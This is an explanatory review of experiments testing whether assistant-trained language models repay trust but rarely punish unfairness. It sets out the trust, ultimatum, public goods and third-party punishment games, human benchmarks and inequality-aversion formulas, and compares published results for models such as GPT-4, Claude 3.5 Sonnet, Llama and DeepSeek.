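# Do Aligned Language Models Repay Kindness but Fail to Punish Unfairness?

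## The hypothesis and the games that test it

Reciprocity means answering kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. Positive reciprocity is giving up something to benefit someone who has been kind or trusting. Negative reciprocity is giving up or risking something to impose a loss on someone who has been unfair or has stopped cooperating. People sometimes reciprocate because a good relationship benefits them in the long run, which Collins, in *Reciprocity*, calls instrumental reciprocity. But they also reciprocate with strangers they will never meet again, and economists try to isolate this intrinsic reciprocity with small games played for money.

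Researchers have begun to test language models with the same games, partly because companies now let models shop and negotiate for their customers. One hypothesis from this work is that models trained to be helpful assistants repay kindness much as people do but mostly fail to punish unfairness. The closest published statement of it is in *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which describes "passive compliance" in such models, meaning that they keep cooperating with partners who take advantage of them.

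The hypothesis bundles three claims:

- Models repay trust.
- Models rarely punish.
- Alignment training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) causes both habits.

A model that keeps every unit entrusted to it and never punishes anybody would count against the hypothesis, which also predicts that the model repays trust. If a model already repaid trust and let unfairness pass before its alignment training, the hypothesis would describe its behavior correctly but be wrong about the cause. Jung and colleagues can say little about causes, since they compare assistants such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reasoning models from other families, such as DeepSeek-R1-7b, and these differ in much more than one stage of training. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) reported an earlier hint in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*. Among the GPT-3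 models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, the larger ones more often chose options that look cooperative, while size made little difference in the other models.

### How a model comes by its habits

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues any document it is given. Given the rules of a bargaining game and a blank for the move, it writes a plausible continuation, which could be a generous player's move, a greedy player's move, or a textbook's remark about equilibrium.

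Alignment training comes next, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good answers to a set of prompts. In preference or reward optimisation, the model produces its own answers and the training favours the better ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and a second model trained to predict their judgements supplies the reward. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a second model. Group relative policy optimisation samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and reinforces those above the group's average. An instruction-tuned model has gone through alignment training and answers without a long reasoning stage. A reasoning model has had further training, often on problems with checkable solutions, to write out extended reasoning before it answers.

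Alignment training might produce this asymmetry because demonstrations of good assistants are full of patience and contain few cases of an assistant accepting a loss to hurt somebody, and raters presumably reward the same manner. This is only a conjecture, and testing it requires comparing the same model at successive stages of training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for seven openly released model families, each with a base, a fine-tuned and a preference- or reward-optimised version. It found that the trained versions on average cooperate less than the base models in long repeated games, which is evidence against the view that alignment training simply makes models nicer. The models in the last stage were trained in different ways, and include chat models trained on preferences and a mathematics model trained by reinforcement learning.

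### Games of trust and bargaining

The trust game measures positive reciprocity. Johnson and Mislin's *Cultures of Kindness* describes the original design, in which a sender and a trustee each start with 10 dollars and never learn who the other is. The sender passes on any part of the 10 dollars, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns as much or as little of the tripled sum as he likes. If the sender passes on 6 dollars, the trustee receives 18, and the sender is back at 10 if the trustee returns 6. The return share, the fraction of the multiplied sum that the trustee returns, is then 6/18, or one third. The sender breaks even at one third whatever amount he sends, because someone who sends x needs x back out of 3x.

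The return that splits the money evenly is less fixed, because it depends on whether the trustee starts with any money. In many replications the trustee starts with none. If the sender then hands over all 10, the trustee equalizes the payoffs by returning 15 of the 30, a return share of one half. A trustee who started with 10 would have to return 20. So a model that returns half may have split the money equally or kept a large advantage, depending on whether the prompt gives the trustee starting money.

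The standard human benchmark is *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), which pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that senders pass on about 50% of their money on average. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives the usual return by trustees as about 37% of the tripled amount. In *The determinants of trust*, a survey experiment with representative samples in six rich countries, senders gave 6 units of 10 and trustees returned 34%. At these rates senders roughly break even, since 5 units sent bring back 5.55 at a return share of 37% and 5.10 at 34%. Results vary widely between experiments. In an earlier, smaller version of their analysis, Johnson and Mislin cite one study where senders passed on 31% and another where they passed on 76%, and they attribute about 40% of the variation in sending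 and 30% of the variation in returning to details of procedure. A five-point difference between a model and the human mean is therefore unremarkable.

The standard test of negative reciprocity is the ultimatum game. A proposer divides 10 units and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder accepts, both get their share; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who rejects an offer of 2 units therefore gives up 2 to deprive the proposer of 8. If both players were purely self-interested, responders would accept any positive amount and proposers, knowing this, would offer the minimum. But *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003), which pooled 75 results from 37 papers, found a mean offer of 40.4% and a rejection rate of 16.2%. The overall rejection rate is modest because most proposers don't risk a low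 offer. *Social preferences across different populations*, another meta-analysis, found that most responders reject offers of 20% or less.

In the same work, proposers offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the offer. Part of their apparent fairness is therefore fear of rejection. A trustee doesn't face that risk, so the share he returns is a clearer sign of kindness.

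Experimenters can have a responder answer one concrete offer, or have him name the least he would accept before he sees any offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found people less willing to accept when they had to commit in advance, so the two methods are not interchangeable. Some work on models uses the advance method. For example, in one prompt from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), another player is dividing 100 dollars and the model must state the least it would take, as a single integer. Chan and colleagues made a bigger change to the game. In their version, a responder who rejects an offer loses his own share but the proposer keeps his, so a rejection may express wounded pride but does not punish the proposer.

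In all of these comparisons, models differ from people in that they always play for hypothetical money. Both ultimatum meta-analyses exclude experiments with hypothetical money because people may decide differently when nothing is at stake. When a model gives up 2 units to punish a proposer, it loses nothing it could have spent, because the units exist only in the prompt.

### Games with defection and punishment

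In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Jung and colleagues use, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, a player therefore always earns more by defecting, 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, but two defectors earn only 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

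In repeated games, players can respond to each other's past moves, and researchers often count a switch to defection as punishment. But against a partner who keeps defecting, the switch raises a player's own earnings from 0 to 1, so a selfish player would make it without any wish to punish. Any cost comes later, because retaliation may start a feud between players who could have gone back to earning 3 each. Punishing a partner at a cost to oneself is easily confused with simply cooperating less. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026), for example, defines negative reciprocity as a willingness to punish defectors at personal cost, but its formal model represents this as a reduction in cooperation.

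A public goods game with a punishment stage separates them. Suppose four players have 10 units each and can contribute to a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 20. If one player keeps his 10, the pot doubles to 60, so the contributors get 15 each and the free rider has 25. Each player may then pay 1 unit to remove 3 from another. A contributor who spends 2 falls to 13 and cuts the free rider to 19. If all three contributors spend 2, the free rider drops to 7, less than the 10 he would have had if nobody had contributed. This is costly punishment, which means paying from one's own earnings to reduce another's. In a single round the punisher gets nothing back for it, yet people punish even when no later round could reward them.

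The third-party punishment game also removes the personal grievance. One player divides 10 units with another and keeps 9. An observer with 5 units can then spend some of them, and each unit spent removes 3 from the divider. If the observer spends 2, the divider and the observer each end with 3, and the victim still has 1. Nobody has wronged the observer, so the spending reflects a willingness to pay to enforce a norm, or a dislike of seeing one person far ahead of another.

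### Four players and what each would do

These games show motives only indirectly, through players' choices. Working out what players with known motives would do as trustee and as responder helps show what a choice can reveal.

A payoff maximiser cares only about his own earnings, so he returns nothing as a trustee in a one-shot game and accepts any positive offer as a responder.

A player averse to inequality dislikes being behind and also, less strongly, being ahead. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt wrote this down in 1999, and *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies their formula to models:

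- when behind, satisfaction = own payoff − α × (other's payoff − own payoff)
- when ahead, satisfaction = own payoff − β × (own payoff − other's payoff)

The paper gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. A responder offered x out of 10 values accepting at x − α(10 − 2x) and rejecting at 0, so his minimum acceptable offer is 10α/(1 + 2α). This minimum is 2.7 units at α = 0.6 and 3.3 at α = 1, which is consistent with people's tendency to refuse offers of 2.

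As a trustee, the same player loses 1 for each unit he returns and narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 2β to him, or 0.4 to 0.6 at the typical values. Since that is less than 1, he keeps everything. He returns money only if β exceeds one half, and then he continues until the two players are level. An inequality-averse player with typical human parameters therefore punishes but does not repay, the reverse of the pattern hypothesized for models. A player who fits the hypothesis would have α near zero and β above one half. The typical values are uncertain, since *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* reports that economists still have no consensus on what is plausible. Real trustees do return more than a third on average, so either many people have a high β or something besides inequality motivates them.

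A reciprocator looks at intentions. Collins describes a variant of the ultimatum game in which the proposer has only two options. Responders tend to reject an offer of 2 dollars out of 10 when the proposer could have split the money equally, but they tend to accept the same offer when the proposer's only alternative was to keep all 10. A player who cared only about amounts would respond the same way in both cases. As a trustee, the reciprocator pays back a sender who took a risk on him, but he would owe nothing if the money had come from a coin toss.

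The last of the four players maximises the total that both players earn. This player has α = −½ and β = ½, which reduces the formula to half the sum of the two payoffs. Rejecting an offer destroys 10 units, so this player accepts any offer, including zero. As a trustee, this player is indifferent to how much to return, because returning money doesn't change the total.

| Player | Trustee with no money of his own, holding 30 after the sender gave all 10 | Offered 2 of 10 when an equal split was possible | Offered 2 of 10 when the alternative was nothing |
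|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | Returns 0 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Inequality-averse, typical values | Returns 0 (15 if β is above ½) | Rejects | Rejects |
| Reciprocator | Returns more than the 10 risked | Rejects | Accepts |
| Total maximiser | Any amount | Accepts | Accepts |

A model that accepts every offer could be purely selfish, or it could care only about the total the pair receives and not about who gets what. Offered 1 unit in 10, a selfish player accepts because he gains 1, and a total maximiser accepts because the pair gains 10. Acceptance alone does not reveal kindness, so researchers also have to look at how the model behaves as proposer. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) had models play both sides of the ultimatum game. BFI's research brief of the same name (2026) distinguishes a self-interested mode, a human-like mode that rejects low offers,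 and an altruistic mode, identified mainly by the model giving away considerably more than half as proposer.

The trustee's choice is more informative. In a one-shot game, the trustee has no chance to earn back what it returns, so a high return share rules out the pure payoff maximiser. This assumes that the model has registered that the game is one-shot, since a selfish player who expected further rounds might return money as an investment. A high return share doesn't show which of the other motives is at work. Collins makes the same point about people, whose returns fit altruism and inequality aversion as well as reciprocity.

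A model that returns a lot and accepts every offer fits the hypothesis, but it fits a total maximiser equally well if that player breaks ties in the other player's favour. Changing how much the other player receives per dollar given separates the two explanations. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* includes a dictator game over 100 dollars in which each dollar given away becomes four. A total maximiser gives all 100, while a payoff maximiser gives none. A player averse to inequality gives 20 if their β is above one fifth, which leaves both players with 80.

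### Measures for repeated play

Average cooperation over a long game is a poor measure of reciprocity, because a player who cooperates at random half the time can have the same average as one who mirrors a partner's every move. Affonso therefore splits each model's choices by what its partner did in the previous round. Cooperation after cooperation is the probability that a model cooperates when its partner has just cooperated, and the forgiveness rate is the probability that it cooperates when its partner has just defected. The difference between the two measures how much the partner's last move affects the model's choice.

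Suppose a partner cooperates six times and defects four times, and a player cooperates after five of the cooperative moves and after one of the defections. The player's cooperation rate is 83% after cooperation and 25% after defection (the forgiveness rate), a gap of 58 points. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, has rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. Players who always cooperate and players who always defect both have a gap of zero, so the two rates have to be reported with it. The hypothesis predicts high cooperation after cooperation and a high forgiveness rate. Maximising the joint total predicts the same pattern, because with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating raises that total from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 5 against a defector.

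Jung and colleagues use a narrower measure they call the conditional cooperation drop. It compares how often a model cooperates after rounds in which both players cooperated with how often it does so after rounds in which it cooperated and its partner defected. The forgiveness rate also counts what a player does after both have defected, which can change the result considerably. Suppose a model faces a constant defector for 20 rounds, cooperates in the first two and defects from then on. Its forgiveness rate is 1 in 19, about 5%, so it seems to retaliate almost every time. But the partner exploited it only twice, and the model cooperated again after one of those rounds.

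## One-shot games: returning trust and answering unfair offers

One-shot trust and ultimatum games test two of the hypothesis's claims, that models repay trust and that they rarely punish, without the complication of future rounds. The best support comes from a 2024 experiment in which the same models played both games. All five chatbots put more weight on the other player's earnings than people do when repaying trust, and four were also more willing than people to accept low offers. But an early version of GPT-4 mostly failed to repay kindness, and one small model requires about half the money in the ultimatum game, more than most people do.

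### Chatbots that played both games

*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared how OpenAI's chatbots and tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries played a set of classic games. ChatGPT-4's behavior was statistically indistinguishable from that of a randomly chosen person. Where the chatbots differed from the typical person, they tended to be more altruistic and cooperative. Mei and colleagues estimated that the chatbots act as if they maximize the average of their own and their partner's payoffs.

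Several of the same researchers then extended the comparison to five companies' models in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They collected 50 answers per game from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, and reused the earlier human data. Players in the ultimatum game divided 100 dollars. In the trust game, the trustee held 150 dollars after an investor had sent 50.

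As trustees, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to return 100 of the 150 dollars, which is the investment plus half the profit. That is a return share of two thirds, while people usually return about 37%. To compare all five models with people, Xie and colleagues fitted this formula to the choices:

satisfaction = [b × (own payoff)^r + (1 − b) × (partner's payoff)^r]^(1/r)

The weight b is 1 for a player who cares only about his own payoff and 0 for one who cares only about his partner's. With r set to one half, b was 0.475 for human trustees and ranged from 0.368 (Claude) to 0.435 (Llama) for the five models, so every model gave the investor's payoff more weight than people did.

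As a responder, Llama required 50 dollars, an equal split, while the other four models required much less. Xie and colleagues measured how far each player's earnings fell short of what a purely selfish responder would earn against human proposers. The mean squared shortfall was 0.14 for Llama, 0.09 for people, and 0.02 or less for the other four models. A responder falls short only by rejecting money, so these four must have been willing to accept offers that many people refuse. Newer versions may be even more willing to accept such offers, since a later release of GPT-4 came closer to the selfish benchmark as a responder than an earlier one.

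Four of the five models therefore behave as the hypothesis predicts, but their motive is harder to identify. If the investor started with 100 dollars and kept the 50 he didn't send, a trustee who returned 50 would leave both players with 100. Returning 100 leaves the trustee with 50 and the investor with 150, which a player averse to inequality would never choose. The models may be following a simpler rule of sharing the profit, since returning 100 leaves each player 50 dollars better off than at the start.

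Mei and colleagues estimate that chatbots maximise the players' average payoff, but that doesn't explain these returns, because the amount returned doesn't change the average.

### GPT-4 after a kind or unkind move

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, reported that GPT-4 did nearly the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. It repaid kindness less than people do and had a strong tendency to retaliate. They asked the model to imagine taking part in a laboratory experiment and to reason step by step before answering. The games came from a 2002 study of people by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In each game, GPT-4 chooses between two ways to divide points between itself and another player, A, who in some versions has already made a kind or unkind move. Their reported percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per game.

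In one game, which resembles a trust game without the multiplication, player A could take 800 points and leave GPT-4 with nothing. Instead, A lets GPT-4 choose between keeping all 800 and splitting them equally. GPT-4 split the points in 20% of runs, compared with 87% when it faced the same choice without any prior move by A. It was therefore less generous when A had taken a risk on it.

In another game, GPT-4 gets 400 points either way and only decides whether A gets 400 or 750. When A had made no move, GPT-4 chose 750 for A in 87% of runs. When A had first passed up an outcome that gave him 750 and GPT-4 nothing, GPT-4 chose 750 for A in 47% of runs according to the paper's full results, but about 20% according to its text. Among people, 94% gave A the 750. Leng and Yuan suspect that the model could not reason well about other players' intentions.

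This is direct evidence against the claim that models repay kindness, although it concerns a single model from 2023. The evidence that GPT-4 retaliates is weaker than Leng and Yuan's summary suggests, because it comes mostly from games in which GPT-4 declined to be generous after A had behaved badly, and declining either cost it nothing or left it with more money.

In four other games, GPT-4 could punish A by giving up some of its own points. A first turns down a division of 750 each. GPT-4 then chooses either to take 200 and leave A with 800, or to take a smaller amount (0, 50, 100 or 150, depending on the game) and leave A with nothing. GPT-4 took the 200 in every run, even when giving up only 50 points would have left A with nothing.

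When Leng and Yuan told GPT-4 that A belonged to a different group, it punished in 60%, 47% and 67% of runs in the versions where punishing left it with 50, 100 and 150 points, respectively. It never punished when doing so left it with nothing. GPT-4 was therefore able to punish in these games, but it never did without the group label, which supports the claim that models rarely punish.

Leng and Yuan also estimated GPT-4's preferences. Translated into Fehr and Schmidt's formula, their estimates are α = 0.08 for the dislike of being behind and β = 0.37 for the dislike of being ahead. A responder with these values accepts anything above about 0.7 units out of 10, and a trustee with β below one half keeps everything. By these estimates, GPT-4 is close to a payoff maximiser in both roles. But GPT-4 usually split 800 points when A had made no move, which a player with β = 0.37 would not do, so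 no single set of preferences describes it well.

### What models expect a trustee to return

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026, including models from the GPT-5, Llama, Qwen and Claude 3.5 families. Its main experiment measures how much a model expects trustees to return, not how much the model would return itself.

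The model is prompted to imagine being a behavioral economist and sees the results of five earlier pairs, in which the senders passed on 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dollars out of 10. It then predicts what fraction the next trustee will return. A program uses this prediction to generate five new results. For example, if the model predicts 0.4, a trustee holding 15 dollars returns about 6. The model sees the new results and predicts again.

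Five results provide little evidence, so each prediction partly reflects the model's own expectation, and the influence of the starting point fades over 30 rounds. Yan and colleagues ran 270 such chains for each model, starting from return shares between 0.1 and 0.9.

In Johnson and Mislin's human data, the mean return share is 0.372, with a standard deviation of 0.114. GPT-4.1's expected returns came closest to the human distribution, while those of Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 were lower than what people return. The distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each had two separate peaks, as would happen if the model alternated between two assumptions about how a trustee behaves.

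Yan and colleagues also put models in the trustee's role, showed them one earlier pair, and tried to predict how much they would return. For GPT-4.1, predictions that used its elicited expectation correlated with its actual returns at 0.82. Predictions that assumed all return shares were equally likely beforehand reached 0.79, so the elicited expectation added little beyond the example and the amount sent. The experiment shows that many models can estimate roughly what people return, but it provides only weak evidence that they would return as much themselves.

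Models that gave riskier answers on a safety benchmark had expectations closer to the human distribution (the correlation between risk score and distance from people was −0.58, p = 0.039). This would fit the idea that safety training moves models away from human norms, but it could easily be chance, because Yan and colleagues tried three benchmarks and the other two showed no significant relationship.

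### Ultimatum offers from 10 to 10,000 dollars

The most detailed recent evidence on the ultimatum game comes from Araujo and Uhlig's BFI working paper. They tested six models with sums of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. They also varied whether the model played for itself or advised a human user, and whether the opponent was a person or another AI. They planned 50 answers for each combination, each from a fresh conversation, and discarded answers that were incomplete or didn't add up. Proposers had to state how much they would offer, and responders the lowest share they would accept. Both had to give reasons, and no prompt gave the model a goal.

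| Model | Average offer as proposer | Average minimum acceptable offer as responder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The same model can switch between the three modes that Araujo and Uhlig describe (payoff-maximising, human-like and altruistic) when the stakes or the players change.

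Most models offered a smaller share as the stakes grew. For each tenfold increase in the sum, the average offer fell by about 13 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, 9 for Llama 3.3 70B, and 5 for both DeepSeek and Mistral. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed. Gemma's rose on average, but not in every condition. When Gemma played for itself against another AI, its fitted offer fell from 50% of $10 to 5% of $10,000. When it advised a human who faced an AI, the offer it recommended rose from about zero to 86%.

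Who plays makes an even bigger difference. With 10 dollars at stake, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% to another AI when it played for itself, but only about 20% when it advised a human. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini, Mistral and Llama 3.2 3B all offered more to people than to other AIs. DeepSeek had the largest increase, at 27 percentage points, while Gemma offered people 24 points less than it offered other AIs.

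Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training models to be helpful and polite causes the altruistic mode. The models' own explanations suggest that very generous offers can also come from caution, since many of these explanations treat rejection as the main danger. For example, Mistral advised a user to keep 1 dollar and offer 9 to an AI so that the user would be likely to get something.

Low offers also lose money. Araujo and Uhlig calculated that if people rejected every offer below 25%, a person who followed GPT-5 mini's advice when making an offer to another person would give up about 92% of what he could have earned. GPT-5 mini plays the textbook equilibrium, but a payoff maximiser who expected people to reject low offers would offer more.

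### Ultimatum offers that models accept

Most people reject offers of 20% or less. On average, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma and DeepSeek would all accept 20%, which supports the claim that models fail to punish unfairness. This is more striking because the models had to name their minimum in advance, which makes people less willing to accept.

Mistral and Llama 3.2 3B are exceptions. Mistral's minimum acceptable offer was close to half whatever the stakes and whoever was playing, though its individual answers varied widely. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only half or more in three of the four pairings. In the fourth, where it played for itself against another AI, its minimum was more than 40 points lower than when it played for itself against a human.

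When Llama 3.3 70B played for itself against another AI, its fitted minimum rose from about 2% of the total at $10 to about 53% at $10,000, a large change that the averages also obscure. In the other pairings it accepted almost anything. DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 3.2 3B became less demanding on average as the stakes grew, and the amount made no difference to GPT-5 mini.

Whether the proposer is a human or an AI has no consistent effect either. When they played for themselves, DeepSeek and Llama 3.2 3B demanded more from a human proposer than from an AI, while Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B demanded less. This counts against the idea that training taught all these models to defer to people, since they should then all have demanded less from human proposers.

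### Which player each model resembles

GPT-5 mini is the clearest payoff maximiser, since it offers almost nothing and accepts almost anything. When Llama 3.3 70B plays for itself against a person, it looks more like a maximiser of the two players' combined payoff. It offers most of the money and accepts nearly any offer, which makes sense for a player whose only goal is to avoid a rejection, which would leave both players with nothing. But it recommends low offers when it advises a human, so this description fits only its play for itself.

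DeepSeek and Gemma behave like players with a weak aversion to inequality. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a minimum acceptable offer of 16.5% implies an α of about 0.25, and a minimum of 11.8% implies about 0.15. Typical human values are 0.6 to 1.0. Mistral's minimum of 46.7% would require an α of about 7, but a player who disliked being behind that much would never offer 62% of the money, so Mistral fits none of the four players.

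Araujo and Uhlig's experiment cannot identify a reciprocator, because it doesn't vary what else the proposer could have done. Leng and Yuan did vary player A's alternatives, and GPT-4 was less generous after a kind move than after no move, whereas a reciprocator would have been more generous.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come closest to fitting the hypothesis: they return more than people do and accept low offers. The evidence for this combination comes from 2024 models, and Araujo and Uhlig's newer experiment doesn't include a trust game.

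### Recall, stated goals and imaginary money

The ultimatum game is so well known that a model may reproduce published results. An early experiment shows how hard this is to rule out. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, gave five OpenAI models short scenes such as one in which Mr. Wagner has 10 dollars and offers Ms. Huang 4 of them. The scenes covered every whole-dollar offer from 0 to 10 and used 10,000 pairs of names. They then compared how likely each model was to continue with "accept" or "reject".

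The largest model followed the human pattern closely. It almost always predicted acceptance for offers of half or more and rarely did for offers of 0 or 1 dollar. The smaller models gave about the same acceptance rate whatever the offer. The largest model's predictions also varied with the names, with men accepting 2 dollars from women 60% of the time and women accepting 2 dollars from men only 20% of the time. These results measure how well a model predicts other people's decisions, and a model could predict rejections perfectly without ever rejecting an offer made to it.

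Aher and colleagues acknowledge that the models had almost certainly been trained on descriptions of these experiments. To deal with this, they wrote new versions of the paper's three other experiments, but not of the ultimatum game.

A model that recalls the literature on these games could answer either way, because the literature contains both the theoretical prediction and the human results that contradict it. GPT-5 mini's near-zero minimum could come from a textbook, and Llama 3.1 405B's demand for half could just as easily come from a description of human fairness.

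Araujo and Uhlig consider whether models parrot the experimental literature and conclude from the models' explanations that such parroting plays little or no role. Those explanations are weak evidence. In many of them, the models repeat the standard equilibrium argument, and in some they mention tit-for-tat, which makes no sense in a single round. Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn that a model's explanation does not reliably show how it arrived at its offer.

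Most of the models tested in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game when the experimenters steered them toward sadness or disgust, as people do. *Sparks of Rationality* suggests that the models may have picked up this effect from the many published descriptions of the game. A better test would change the rules so that no published answer applies. GPT-4 behaved much less like a person in Leng and Yuan's games, which are less famous than the ultimatum game. We would expect this if recall produces some of the human-like results elsewhere, though poor reasoning could also explain it.

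A model's choice also depends on any goal stated in the prompt. The trustee's prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) includes the words "the goal for each player is to earn more", so a model that keeps the money may only be following instructions. The responder's prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* states no goal, so the model has to supply its own.

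Results from these two kinds of prompts are not comparable, and a difference between two studies may come from a single sentence in the prompt. The story around the payoffs can also affect results. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 responded mainly to the structure of trust games, while Llama was more sensitive to context. Personas also add variation.

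Some researchers try to make the money seem real. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), the responder reads in its prompt that the proposer's 100 tokens "have real monetary value", but the model still has nothing to gain or lose.

Araujo and Uhlig found that several models make much lower offers when the prompt mentions 10,000 dollars instead of 10. The models may have learned from text that people bargain harder over large sums. It is unclear whether they would do the same with a budget they could actually spend.

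## Paying to punish in groups and as an outside observer

Models behave very differently from one game to the next when punishing means spending money they already have rather than turning down an offer. In groups of seven, GPT-4o almost never punished, yet contributions stayed fairly high. As outside observers of an uneven split between two strangers, several models punished far more often than people do. DeepSeek-V3 almost never punished in groups but punished far more often than people as an observer, so the variation can't simply be due to some models being more punitive than others.

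### How people punish in groups

Without punishment, people typically contribute about half their tokens in the first round of a public goods game and less as the game goes on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compares models with people in well-known experiments where players receive 20 tokens per round. In those experiments, a punishment stage raised final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to about 15.

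Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found in 2008 that players in some societies punish people who contribute a lot as well as free riders. Punishing high contributors weakens the incentive to contribute. Some of this punishment may be retaliation by free riders against the cooperators who punished them.

When people can choose, they come to prefer groups that allow punishment. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, players chose every round between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and a group whose members could do neither. By the final rounds, about 93% chose the group with punishments and rewards, including people who had avoided it at first. Players assigned 1.66 punishments for every reward.

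### Groups of seven models

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a 15-round version of the 2006 experiment with seven agents, all using the same language model. In each round, every agent picks a group, with or without sanctions, and contributes up to 20 tokens to that group's pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among the group's members. Each member of the sanctioning group then gets another 20 tokens to reward or punish other members. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment takes 3 away. Agents keep whatever they don't spend. The prompt explains the rules and recent history but doesn't state a goal.

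These punishments are strong enough to deter free riding. Each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens, and if all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, the contributor gets back one seventh of that, about 0.23. An agent that withholds all 20 tokens therefore keeps 20 and forgoes about 4.6, a gain of 15.4. Five punishment tokens would remove 15, leaving the free rider slightly ahead. If each of the six other members spends one token, the free rider loses 18 and ends up about 2.6 tokens worse off than if it had contributed.

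The six also have a selfish reason to punish. The missing contribution costs each of them 4.6 tokens per round, so a member that spends 1 token recovers it several times over if the free rider contributes in the next round. But a member that leaves the punishing to others gets the same benefit without spending anything, as long as the others spend enough.

| Players | Type | Punishments per reward | Average contribution (of 20) | Choosing the sanctioning group |
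|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 1.66 | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 0.00 | 13.7 | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction-tuned | 0.05 | 14.3 | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.06 | 18.7 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction-tuned | 0.50 | 14.9 | 58.9% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 0.08 | 9.2 | 47.6% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 0.22 | 9.3 | 42.9% |
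| o1-mini | Reasoning | 0.60 | 5.4 | 28.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 0.71 | 11.1 | 100% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 0.88 | 12.6 | 70.5% |

The figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from a single run each, and those for the other models are averages of five.

Every model rewarded more than it punished, while people did the reverse. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest ratios of punishment to reward among the instruction-tuned models, yet they sustained high contributions, and Llama matched the human average. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say this makes it unclear whether models understand deterrence or merely optimize for positive interactions.

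But rewards can deter free riding too. Suppose each member gives 3 tokens to every other member who contributed and nothing to one who didn't. The free rider misses out on 18 tokens, as much as six punishment tokens would remove, while the contributors receive as much as they give. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment token destroys four (the one spent and the three removed). A player that cared only about the group's total would therefore never punish just to retaliate. Withholding a reward from a free rider is a mild form of negative reciprocity that can't be detected from the ratio of punishments to rewards.

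The ratio also doesn't show how much agents punish. Since rewards don't change the total, the average agent should earn 40 tokens per round, plus 0.6 for each token it contributes and minus 4 for each token it spends on punishment. Llama's reported earnings are about 4 tokens lower than they would be without punishment, which implies that each agent spends roughly one token per round on punishment. The same calculation gives about one for medium-effort o3-mini, 0.7 for DeepSeek-V3 and almost none for GPT-4o. So Llama and medium-effort o3-mini seem to punish about equally. Llama's ratio is 0.06 and o3-mini's is 0.71 because Llama gives far more rewards.

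The instruction-tuned models also had little to punish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count an agent as a free rider if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer, and none of these four models produced any. Even people might rarely punish in such a group, so the low ratios are weak evidence that the models are unwilling to. However, nearly half of GPT-4o's contributions were below 15 tokens, so it did let smaller shortfalls pass.

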